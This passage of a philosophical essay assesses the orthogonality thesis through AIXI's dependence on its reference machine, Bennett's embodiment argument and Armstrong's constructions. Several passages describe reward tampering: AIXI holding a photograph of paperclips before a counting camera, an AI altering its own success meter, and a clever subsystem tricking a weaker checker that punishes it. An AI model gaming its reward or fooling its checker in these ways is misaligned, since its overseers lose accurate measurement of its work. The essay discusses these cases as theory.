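While AIXI presses the left button, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so its degree of belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. AIXI is therefore almost certain that the right button leads to hell, and the expected value of pressing it is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, just under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would in fact give the maximum reward for ever.

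The habit can be a very poor one. Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it will follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The exception is an AIXI that looks only one step ahead, which Leike and Hutter call "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

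They also construct an "indifference prior" for an AIXI that lives for a fixed number of steps, $m$. Their machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key, and reverses the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. All keys have the same length, so they get equal weight, and pressing left leads to the same mixture of outcomes as pressing right. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is more contrived than the dogmatic one. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if AIXI lives longer than $m$ steps on the same machine.

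### What becomes of AIXI's high score

AIXI gets the top Legg-Hutter score only if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, with an arbitrarily small difference in expected reward. In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score almost as low as any agent could, because some computable policies do.

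They get a similar result by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some environment gives zero reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. If the measure gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With another reference machine, a policy of doing nothing can get nearly the highest intelligence score of any policy.

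This was a setback for the theory. In 2012, Hutter had described AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. Three years later, he co-wrote the paper that called AIXI a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

Pareto optimality, a weaker notion, was a possible way around the problem because it doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, meets this standard. For any policy and any rival, they construct a "buddy environment" that rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival once the two act differently.

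Some guarantees still hold whatever the agent's prior. In certain environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks further and further ahead will eventually do as well as possible. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than AIXI does, has a broader guarantee. In any computable environment, and for every choice of universal machine, the average gap between its performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter (2017) call this standard, weak asymptotic optimality, the only known nontrivial objective notion of optimality for such agents.

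But BayesExp has to try things even when it expects them to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap it can't leave, where even the best policy gets very little reward. And because an agent either passes or fails the standard over an infinite future, the standard can't measure how intelligent the agent is.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* doubts that forced exploration is the answer, because an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly anyway. If the prior is bad, the agent might still believe in some disastrous world that the exploration period could not rule out. The basic problem remains that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

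### Bennett's first step

Bennett's argument against the orthogonality thesis starts from AIXI's dependence on its universal machine. Because the machine interprets everything AIXI does, he counts it as AIXI's body. We can make AIXI behave as well or as badly as we like by changing the machine. He says the same is true of all agents and concludes that intelligence is fundamentally tied to embodiment.

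Leike and Hutter's theorems support the claim about AIXI's performance. They bear less clearly on bodies, because the universal machine $U$ supplies AIXI's expectations and doesn't run AIXI. Two AIXIs with different universal machines are more like a trusting person and a paranoid one than like the same mind in two bodies. If we count $U$ as part of AIXI's program, the theorems show only the uncontroversial point that different programs can differ in intelligence.

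The theorems also don't fully support generalizing from AIXI to all agents. Leike and Hutter extend their results to Bayesian agents in general, provided we can reweight the possible worlds freely, but not to every agent. BayesExp's guarantee doesn't depend on the machine.

Bennett can reach his conclusion with a simpler argument, however. We could alter an ordinary computer so that whenever it receives the exact code of the world's best chess program, it resigns on the first move. It runs all other programs as before, so it is still a general-purpose computer, but the best chess program now loses every game on it. We could alter a computer in the same way to make any program produce any behaviour that a computer can produce, just as crossed wiring reversed the lamp's behaviour. This argument doesn't need AIXI or a prior, and it applies to every agent that runs a program.

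### Could we agree on a reference machine?

One reply is that the machines in these examples are perverse, and that a natural one would give sensible scores. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define this by how easily universal machines can imitate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when it needed a shorter interpreter, and looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines were the most basic, but no such distribution exists.

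We might instead require that the interpreters between our machine and some standard one be short in both directions. As Leike and Hutter point out, this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. It also still allows some dogmatic machines. By their figures, a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1/1,024 needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the dogma, but that can be as short as "always press left".

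A universal machine is also not necessarily fair. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "universal": the machine can produce every output, it can emulate every other machine, or it gives each output at least some fixed fraction (which could be one in a billion) of the probability that any other machine gives it.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in their favourite languages, as long as they counted the interpreters as part of what they already knew. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine would matter little if the agreed machine gave short codes to the operations that the theory uses most.

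Such a convention would give every policy a definite score that two laboratories would agree on, much as the standard metre lets them agree on lengths. But the representation-free claim would still fail, because the convention fixes only the machine that sets the weights. The same program could produce different policies on different interpreters, and those policies could get different scores on the agreed scale.

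We could also avoid choosing a reference machine and keep only the conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach in its theory and describes it as normal practice in the mathematics of program length. It works well for theorems about prediction, but it would leave almost no conclusions about intelligence. If two agents ever earn different rewards, then by Leike and Hutter's proof each has a buddy environment in which it beats the other. A reference machine can give nearly all the weight to either environment, so each agent outscores the other on some machine, and no ranking of the two holds on all machines.

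### Could we measure intelligence in the real world?

A more practical reply is to test agents in environments that exist rather than in all possible ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It endorses Legg and Hutter's idea of testing decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the part of their measure that requires a reference machine.

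We would still need a range of environments and some way to weight them. Legg and Hutter illustrate why with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes", but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, so a test in this one real environment would rank the less intelligent player first.

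*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a computation that also runs the agent, and measures complexity using that environment as the universal machine. The agent's world therefore determines the reference machine, so nobody has to choose one. Bennett (2023) takes a related approach. He treats cognition as part of the environment, not as a policy that acts on it through an interpreter, and argues that this allows objective claims about intelligence, including upper bounds on it.

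Intelligence can therefore still be objective if we measure it in the real world. Anyone could check whether a program in a particular robot does better than another across a given set of real tasks. But the score would apply to the program and the robot together, so if we moved the program to a robot with a different processor, we would have to test it again.

### Does anyone hold the claim?

The last reply is that the representation-free claim is a straw man. This is largely right about the literature, where the standard wordings of the thesis are all weaker. Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, thinks the constraints on intelligent purpose are strong enough that the thesis deserves a new name. But he bases this on Bostrom's admission that some constraints exist, so his complaint is that the thesis is weak, not that it ignores the body.

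Armstrong cites AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. AIXI has a different version for each universal machine, though people sometimes write as if it were a single agent, and Leike and Hutter showed that some versions are stupid. But Armstrong is arguing only that such agents can exist, so he needs only one universal machine on which AIXI does well.

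This reply defends the orthogonality thesis by giving up the representation-free claim. Bennett's first step is a good argument against that claim, but few people, if any, have defended it in print.

### The verdict, and how far it reaches

The representation-free claim is false. The altered chess computer refutes its first part, that a program has the same intelligence in every body. Its second part, that every body allows every combination of intelligence and goal, fails for any machine with too little memory to be clever. Neither objection depends on the Legg-Hutter measure, so finding a perfect reference machine wouldn't rescue the claim. Leike and Hutter's results also rule out a weaker claim, that an agent's behaviour has a level of intelligence independent of the choice of reference machine.

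Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI does badly on some machines does not refute every form of the orthogonality thesis, though it is often mistaken for such a refutation. The free-body claim requires only that some suitable machine exist for each combination of intelligence and goals, and the fixed-body claim does not compare machines.

In all of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has the same goal, to maximise its reward, and only its skill changes. The theorems therefore show that intelligence depends on the machine, but they can't show that it depends on the goal. To connect the machine to the goal, someone would have to show that a machine works better for some goals than for others.

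## Does a body's bias toward some goals tie intelligence to goals?

Bennett tries to make this connection in the second half of his argument. By then he has argued that an agent's intelligence depends on its body. The abstract of Bennett's preprint covers the remaining distance in a few lines, which amount to this:

1. A body favours some goals over others.
2. Every policy is optimal in the right body.
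3. Every body is optimal for the right goal.
4. Therefore intelligence, embodiment and goals are not independent.

"Policy" must mean something close to a program here. If it meant the resulting behaviour, the same policy would succeed or fail in the same way whatever body produced it.

Between 19 and 20 March 2025, Bennett dropped the word "strong" from the abstract's description of the orthogonality thesis but left the argument the same. In the opening summary of his doctoral dissertation, finished that May, he promises to refute the strong version, but in the chapter itself he calls the orthogonality thesis "clearly wrong" without qualification.

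The argument seems to have received little scrutiny in print and no published reply. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, shows none for Bennett's paper, and the economics index IDEAS lists no works that cite the preprint. Bennett's doctoral thesis has had more scrutiny. His examiners accepted it without corrections, but the remarks he reprints from them are about consciousness and learning, not orthogonality.

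### Software as a state of hardware

As an alternative to computational dualism, Bennett proposes that software is a state of hardware, much as a fist is a state of a hand, rather than a separate mind. He therefore rejects a suggestion he attributes to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that software is immortal because it can move from machine to machine. According to Bennett, copying a program creates a new instance, which is as mortal as the old one.

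Bennett wouldn't accept treating the hardware as the real mind either. A Python script depends on an interpreter written in another language, which depends on machine code, which depends on silicon switches, which depend on the laws of physics. He calls each level an abstraction layer and thinks nobody can know where the layers end, so he wants definitions that hold whatever the lowest layer is.

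He starts from a set of states and assumes only that they differ from one another. He calls any set of states a declarative program, but it works like a fact. For example, "the light is on" is the set of all states in which the light is on, and it is true whenever the world is in one of them.

A body is an abstraction layer with a finite vocabulary of such facts. A statement is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. If $v$ is the vocabulary, the set of possible statements is

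$$L_v=\{\,l\subseteq v:\ \textstyle\bigcap l\neq\varnothing\,\},$$

where $\bigcap l$ is the set of states that make every fact in $l$ true. The condition says that there must be at least one such state. What a body contributes, then, is a limit on which differences between states the agent can register or bring about.

A completion of a statement contains all of that statement's facts and perhaps some others. A task consists of input statements and the completions of those inputs that count as correct outputs. A policy is a statement that constrains what the agent does. Roughly, it is correct for a task if it allows only correct outputs for every input. A policy's weakness is the number of its completions, so a weak policy rules out little.

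### A lamp that learns from one evening

Suppose a lamp's vocabulary has five facts: "asked on", "asked off", "lit", "dark" and "match", which is true when the bulb does what someone has asked. "Asked on, lit, match" is a statement, but "asked on, dark, match" is not, because no state makes all three facts true.

On the first evening someone asks for "on", and the correct output is to be lit. Two simple policies, "lit" and "match", would have produced that output.

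| Policy | Completions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | lit; lit, asked on; lit, asked off; lit, match; lit, asked on, match | 5 |
| Match | match; match, asked on; match, asked off; match, lit; match, dark; match, asked on, lit; match, asked off, dark | 7 |

"Match" is the weaker policy because it leaves open whether the bulb is lit. If someone asks for "off" on the second evening and wants the lamp to obey, "match" gives the right result but "lit" does not.

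Bennett argues that, in general, the weakest policies that fit what an agent has seen so far are the most likely to remain correct. He compares a weaker policy to a tool that does more jobs, such as a hammer that also serves as a paperweight. His rule for choosing between explanations is that they "should be no more specific than necessary". He contrasts this rule with the usual preference for simple explanations, whose simplicity depends on the language used to express them.

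This gives him an upper bound on intelligence, which he understands as the ability to adapt. No agent can adapt more efficiently than one that always embodies the weakest correct policies. In experiments with binary addition and multiplication, a system that preferred weak policies generalised at 110 to 500 per cent of the rate of one that preferred simple policies, and its advantage was greatest when there were few examples.

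The proof in Bennett's 2023 paper assumes that every task is equally likely. This assumption matters even in the lamp example, because if the owner had wanted a light that never went out, "lit" would have been the right lesson to draw from the first evening.

So far this framework seems compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The best way to learn is to pick the weakest correct policy, whatever the task. The body still matters, because it determines which policies are available and how many completions each one has. Bennett accepts that a policy's weakness "may be just as subjective as its complexity", but a measure can depend on the body without depending on the goal.

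### The proof in the doctoral thesis

The doctoral thesis has a theorem called "Intelligence is not independent of goals". The proof uses the notation from his survey, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where software $f_1$ runs in a body $f_2$ within an environment $f_3$, but in the proof $f_3$ also represents the goal.

In the first half of the proof, Bennett argues that for any goal, there is a body that achieves it whatever software it runs, because someone could hard-wire the body to do so. For any goal and any software, there is also a body in which that software fails to achieve the goal. Strictly, he has to exclude goals that no behaviour satisfies and goals that every behaviour satisfies. He concludes that intelligence depends on the body.

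By Bennett's own definition, though, hard-wired success isn't intelligence. A lamp soldered permanently on is perfect for an owner who always wants light, but it can't adapt. Elsewhere in the thesis, he explains that an organism without intelligence would need all its knowledge hard coded from birth, which fits the soldered lamp. This flaw only slightly weakens his argument, since the altered chess computer shows that a program's skill depends on its body without relying on hard-wired success.

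The second half of the proof has to connect the body to goals. Bennett uses $\gamma$ for the behaviour that a particular program produces in a particular body. This behaviour satisfies some goals but not others, so $\gamma$ restricts which goals the agent achieves. He concludes that goals depend on the body.

But he has held the program fixed as well as the body. If we hold only the body fixed, a different program may produce different behaviour and achieve a different goal.

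The restriction is also the same size for every behaviour. If there are $m$ possible behaviours, there are $2^m$ ways to mark each of them as a success or a failure, and the number that mark $\gamma$ as a success is

$$2^{m-1}.$$

Every behaviour $\gamma$ achieves exactly half of the possible goals. A bulb that can be lit or dark has four possible goals in this sense: to be lit, to be dark, to be either, and an impossible goal that neither satisfies. Being lit achieves two of the four, and so does being dark. The proof therefore gives no reason to think some behaviours suit more goals than others.

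Bennett concludes that because intelligence depends on the body, and the body is goal directed, "intelligence is inevitably goal directed". One problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. If Ann and Ben share a restaurant bill, the total depends on both their orders. That links Ann's order to Ben's through the total, but we may still learn nothing about Ben's order from Ann's.

The other problem is that the orthogonality thesis doesn't deny that intelligence is goal directed. Bostrom assumes that an intelligent agent has some final goal. He claims only that it could be almost any goal, and that which goal an agent has doesn't limit how intelligent it can be.

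Bennett's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He thinks engineers make AI safety harder than necessary by adjusting only the AI, and that they should also adjust the systems around it. Someone who believes in orthogonality could follow this advice too, since a machine with a bad goal does less harm in surroundings that give it little to gain.

### A lamp with a single goal

The argument in the preprint's abstract is looser than the proof, so it might succeed where the proof fails. To test it, suppose a lamp ignores requests and always sends the same signal, either "on" or "off". The wiring is either straight or crossed, and the goal is either light or darkness.

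| Wiring | Signal | Bulb | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | On | Lit | Light |
| Straight | Off | Dark | Darkness |
| Crossed | On | Dark | Darkness |
| Crossed | Off | Lit | Light |

Write $s$ for the signal, $w$ for the wiring and $g$ for the goal. Let $s$ be 1 for "on", $w$ be 1 for crossed wiring and $g$ be 1 for light, and let each be 0 otherwise. The lamp succeeds when $s\oplus w=g$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. All of the following are true:

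$$\forall s\;\forall g\;\exists w:\ s\oplus w=g$$

$$\forall w\;\forall s\;\exists g:\ s\oplus w=g$$

$$\forall w\;\forall g\;\exists s:\ s\oplus w=g$$

The first line is Bennett's slogan that every policy is optimal in the right body. If the signal is "on" and the goal is darkness, crossed wiring keeps the bulb off. The second line is his slogan that every body is optimal for the right goal, since whatever the wiring and the signal, the bulb ends up in a state that someone could want. The third line is that every body can serve every goal if we choose the right signal. A defender of the fixed-body claim would want exactly this, and it is true in the same lamp that makes both slogans true.

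This lamp has almost no skill, so it can't yet test the full claim. We can replace the fixed signal with a small controller whose goal is either light or darkness. The controller stores a description of its own wiring and sends whichever signal achieves its goal. It also solves crosswords on a separate screen, either well or badly. This gives four kinds of controller, each of which can run in straight or crossed wiring. Each body allows both goals at both levels of skill, so the fixed-body claim is true.

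Both slogans are also true in this example, yet no body in it ties skill to goals. The example is artificial, but one consistent case with true premises and a false conclusion is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. So even if Bennett is right that every policy has an ideal body and every body has an ideal goal, this can't refute the fixed-body claim.

His remaining premise is that a body favours some goals over others. This is true of this lamp when the signal is fixed. If the signal is always "on", for example, straight wiring favours light. But if the signal can change, straight wiring serves light and darkness equally well.

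### Why being good for a goal is different from having it

Bennett could fairly object that most bodies are more biased toward some goals than this lamp is. A tall person's body, for example, favours basketball. But many tall people would rather play chess, and those who love basketball aren't necessarily more or less intelligent than those who don't. Their height affects how well they would play basketball. It might also influence what they come to enjoy, but that would need separate evidence.

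In his proof, Bennett treats a goal as a standard that the environment applies to behaviour. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Something can meet a standard without pursuing any goal. For example, a clock stopped at three perfectly meets the standard of showing three o'clock, although it isn't trying to show anything.

The doctoral thesis does give a reason to treat bodies as goal directed in a deeper sense. Bennett argues that change destroys some things and spares others, so whatever persists is a kind of statement about what ought to exist. He calls this the "cosmic ought" and thinks all other goals derive from it, as animals' goals derive from natural selection.

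Bennett applies the idea to everything, including rocks, which last a long time. If everything that exists has goals in this sense, we can't infer from them which final goals an intelligent agent may have. A robot that lasts for a century might make paperclips or count sand that whole time. To link persistence to final goals, Bennett would need to show that lasting a long time requires wanting particular things for their own sake.

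### What a lopsided body can do

Bennett's framework still contains a better argument than his slogans. By the Bekenstein bound, a result in physics, a system of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so every real body has a finite vocabulary. As he puts it, a body "isn't a neutral translator", and some hardware is better for some tasks.

For example, the lamp that learned from one evening has "match" in its vocabulary but not its opposite, "differ". If its owner wants defiance and asks for "on", the lamp should be dark. The weakest policy that gives this result is "dark", so when the owner asks for "off" on the second evening, the lamp stays dark and fails. No other policy in its vocabulary would do better, because none is right on both evenings. A lamp that had "differ" instead of "match" would learn defiance from one example but could never learn obedience.

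This bias is real and affects learning, which is what Bennett means by intelligence. If we judged each lamp by how quickly it learned the task its owner set, the same body would seem clever when the owner wanted obedience and stupid when they wanted defiance.

But this result comes from giving different agents different tests. If every agent in this body takes the same test, agents that want paperclips and agents that want staples will both fail at defiance, because neither can express the policy it requires. This limit lowers all their scores equally, so it doesn't make any final goal a sign of high or low intelligence.

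To refute the fixed-body claim, Bennett needs a bias that affects agents differently depending on what they want, and so prevents a body from combining some goal it can hold with some level of intelligence it can reach. The crossword-solving lamp would have such a bias if wanting light used up memory needed to solve crosswords well, and wanting darkness didn't. Bennett's slogans would still be true of a collection of lamps that included this one, so they can't establish whether the fixed-body claim is true, which depends on facts about particular bodies.

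### Can we hold the body fixed at all?

Bennett might answer that the fixed-body claim makes no sense, because if software is a state of hardware, anyone who changes the program also changes the body. Some living things seem to support this. A slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze, and Bennett describes it as computing the route with its shape. It has no separate program that someone could replace without changing the rest of the organism.

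For machines, however, we can draw the distinction using his own framework. One of his examples is a NAND gate, a circuit that outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Bennett identifies the gate with what stays the same as its inputs and output change. We can treat a robot the same way. Its body is what stays the same when an engineer installs new software, and its program is part of what changes. This distinction doesn't require a mind separate from matter.

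The fixed-body claim is less informative about a slime mould, because very little about it could change while its body stayed the same. If every intelligent agent had to be like that, the claim would be useless to engineers, though not false. Bennett argues that living bodies adapt better than computers because they adapt at lower levels, down to their cells, but it would take a further step to get from how well they adapt to which goals they must have.

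The free-body claim is still harder for him to refute, because he would need a bias that all possible bodies share. His slogan that every policy is optimal in the right body counts against such a bias, and so does the first half of his proof, where he says that for any goal someone could build hardware that achieves it.

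## Testing the intermediate claim: is there some body for every goal?

The free-body claim may be hard to refute, but its defenders still need a reason to think that a suitable body and program exist for each goal. Armstrong makes the fullest attempt to provide that reason.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong's thesis covers highly intelligent agents and excludes a few kinds of goal, but it allows impossible goals because an agent only has to be able to pursue its goal, not achieve it. For example, an agent might want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Armstrong says this agent would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

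He begins with agents that have unlimited resources. AIXI would work with any reward signal, so we could give it any measurable goal by rewarding it for achieving that goal. He also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside. The same predictions would serve an agent that wanted more paperclips and an agent that wanted fewer.

Nobody could build either of these ideal agents, so Armstrong imagines asking one to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the ideal agent's goals. If it succeeded, its design would describe a possible real agent, even though the designer itself was impossible.

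Finally, Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm can have. Then a human society with huge resources and a million years could not design an algorithm with that goal, however much it wanted to. No alien society could design one either, and no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong also counts a society as an algorithm, so a rich society that was highly motivated to achieve G would have to fail as well. He thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

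The argument from the ideal designer assumes that a real agent could be both clever and devoted to G. If none could, the best design available to the designer would be something else. It might be a clever agent with a different goal that happened to serve G, as a factory owner who wants profits may do best to hire engineers who want wages. The thought experiment therefore doesn't prove that such an agent could exist, although it makes it harder to believe that none could.

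The argument from a motivated society has a similar gap. People would make a great many paperclips if someone offered them a fortune, but their final goal would be whatever they wanted the fortune for. In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong suggests a way to close this gap. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. He proposes building the roles of gunman and victim into one machine. One component checks whether the goal is being met and punishes the rest of the machine if it isn't. The rest is a clever system whose main goal is its own survival. The checker can be quite stupid, since it only has to measure progress.

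This seems a better argument than the one from the ideal designer, because its agent has a strange goal but is built from parts that are much less strange. The weakness is that the checker is less intelligent than the rest of the machine, which has every reason to trick it. The design therefore works only for goals whose achievement the checker can measure and the rest of the machine can't fake.

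### What AIXI wants

The same problem affects Armstrong's use of AIXI. In the draft, he wrote that AIXI works for any utility function. In the published version, he claims only that it works for any reward signal, and in a footnote he sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal.

Suppose engineers want AIXI to make paperclips and reward it according to a camera that counts them. If AIXI holds a photograph of a million paperclips in front of the lens, it gets the same reward as for making a million, with much less work. AIXI also starts without the information that paperclips earn the reward. *From AGI to ASI* explains that it infers the reward function from experience, along with the workings of its environment. If the engineers rewarded it for staples instead, its task would change, but its final goal would still be reward.

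Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AIXI in its usual form can only maximise an external reward, and extend it with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and perceptions. They prove that a best policy exists whenever this function is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history settles its value almost exactly.

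They also give an example of a goal that fails this condition. An agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ pays

$$1-\frac{1}{t}.$$

Pressing at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, but never pressing gives nothing. Whichever step the agent chooses, the next would have been better, so there is no best policy. This doesn't count against the free-body claim, because an intelligent agent needn't be perfect. An agent that pressed at step 1,000 would get 0.999 and could reasonably be called intelligent.

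The extended AIXI can have many more final goals than the original. Its goal could be to see as much blue as possible, for example, or to be surprised as often as possible. But these goals can depend only on the agent's history, which includes only what it has done and perceived. If a real heap of paperclips and a perfect fake look the same to the agent, they have the same value. To give AIXI the goal of making real paperclips, a designer would need a rule for counting the paperclips in each candidate world. Each of these worlds is a computer program that needn't label the paperclips it simulates, so it is far from clear how to write such a rule.

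This is a limit of AIXI, not of minds in general. People can care about things they will never perceive, such as whether their grandchildren will be happy after they themselves have died.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also separate from the environment it is trying to understand, so nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action separate agents from their environments in this way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

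A robot's processor is part of the world the robot acts on. If the robot wants paperclips and runs short of metal, it could use the processor's wiring as readily as any other metal. If AIXI controlled the robot, it might learn that opening its case reduces its reward, provided it survived doing so. But in none of the worlds AIXI considers would damage to the processor change how it makes choices.

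AIXI can represent something like death, because some of the programs it considers stop producing perceptions. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose between two actions at every step. Action A always pays 1. Action B pays 2, but half the time it ends everything before paying. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. The values of always choosing A and always choosing B are

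$$V_A=\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1,\qquad V_B=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent is better off choosing A. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's stopping tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They also mention earlier work on agents whose rewards are always negative. Such agents behave suicidally, because getting nothing is better than getting less than nothing.

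Another problem is that AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute to be part of one. If two AIXIs interacted, neither would have the true environment among its candidates. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, any analysis that assumes the true environment is a candidate would not apply.

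Wyeth, announcing his paper with Hutter on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he couldn't find a solid formal proof of the common assumption that AIXI can't work as an agent inside its world. He and Hutter studied what they call joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and its perceptions by the same rules, and their results were mixed. In a very simple world where each perception copies the agent's last action, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident, for some sequences of actions, that the copying will continue. However, after a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it learns to predict this world and any other computable world that involves no chance, whatever actions the agent takes. No computer could generate the sequences that cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one.

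Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older proposal, reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult the same device. This puts the agent in the same class as the environments it reasons about, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a computer could get closer and closer to the answers of one such oracle. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. A more radical model, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as a collection of bits inside the computation that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a convincing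 theory of intelligence.

These problems affect AIXI whatever it is rewarded for, so they don't tie intelligence to particular goals. But they weaken Armstrong's case, because he can't infer from AIXI alone that a clever agent made of matter could have any goal. He has to rely on the ideal designer, or on ways of building real agents such as the gunman and the victim.

### Which goals the constraints remove

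Even if intelligent agents can have a great many goals, there must be some they cannot have. Bostrom lists three exceptions to the thesis, which he regards as weak constraints.

Memory is the simplest. A body that uses $M$ bits to store its goal can hold at most

$$2^M$$

different goals, so 10 bits are enough for 1,024 and no more. A larger memory raises the limit, which means that any goal with a finite description fits in some imaginable body. The physical universe may not have room for all of them. Armstrong excludes such enormous goals, along with any that the agent would need twenty years to check.

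A stupid agent can also store a complex goal if its memory is large enough. If we damaged the planning ability of a clever agent with such a goal, it would become stupid without losing its record of the goal. Bostrom notes that an agent may have a reason to simplify a goal that takes a lot of memory to store. If part of the goal applies only in the event of an alien invasion, the agent might delete that part to save space. This makes some complex goals less likely to last, but an agent can still have them.

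Bostrom's second constraint is that storing a goal may not be enough to have it. A thermostat engraved with "prove the Riemann hypothesis" wouldn't want to prove it. To want this, it would need some way of telling whether one action was more likely than another to lead to a proof. This requirement rules out many combinations of subtle goals and very low intelligence, but far fewer combinations with high intelligence, since a more intelligent agent can generally recognise more ways of making progress.

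Bostrom applies the last constraint, on goals such as the desire to be stupid, only to minds that can modify themselves, so a body that prevents self-modification could avoid it. An agent whose program was stored in a chip that it couldn't alter or reach might stay highly intelligent for years without achieving its goal. The free-body claim also doesn't require an agent to stay intelligent for any particular length of time.

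Some goals of this kind are harder to reconcile with the claim. Gödel showed that any consistent system of reasoning that can handle basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and how to construct one. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove a statement of this type that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Each time the agent became more intelligent, it would have a new statement to prove. He concludes that some motivations are mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence.

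### Does every goal about the world refer to the agent?

Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and this exclusion might cover many more goals than it seems to. Suppose an agent wants to fill the world with paperclips. The agent is part of the world, so if it is powerful, an accurate model of the world has to include it. It might find that the easiest way to "see" more paperclips is to corrupt its own model. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it a second goal of keeping that model accurate. If so, no powerful agent could want only paperclips, and every goal about the physical world would come with a goal about the agent's own mind.

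But an agent can want an accurate model as a means to making paperclips. Before corrupting its model, it would have to use that model to predict the consequences. It would predict that corrupting the model would leave it very satisfied but produce very few paperclips, so an agent that wanted real paperclips would reject the plan.

Miller and colleagues reply in a similar way to the case of an AI that tampers with an internal meter of its own success. They think the AI's final goal was always to maximise the number on the meter, and we would have been wrong to think it was something else. On this view, the AI is an intelligent agent with an unusual goal, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

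The objection also confuses goals that apply to parts of the agent with goals that require a particular level of intelligence. A goal about all the paperclips in the world covers any that the agent makes from its own spare parts, but it doesn't require the agent to be clever or stupid. The troublesome goals are those that require the agent to have a bad model. For example, an agent that wanted all its beliefs to be false would become worse at planning as it succeeded. Armstrong already excludes goals of this kind, such as the desire to be stupid.

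### Are these constraints weak?

Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, argues that at least two of Bostrom's constraints are strong. For any agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to have. Innumerable purposes also undermine themselves, and not only in minds that can rewrite their own code. An agent that wanted to destroy the surroundings it lived in would also endanger itself.

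In his later essay on the "semi-orthogonality hypothesis", Lincoln Cannon says that a simple intelligence can't have a goal that exceeds its "anatomical capacity". He adds that a more complex intelligence may not be able to have every goal a simpler one can, since humans are generally more complex than butterflies but may be incapable of some butterfly goals.

The examples support a claim about each body taken separately. Refuting the free-body claim would take a single goal that no body can hold. In symbols, the difference is between

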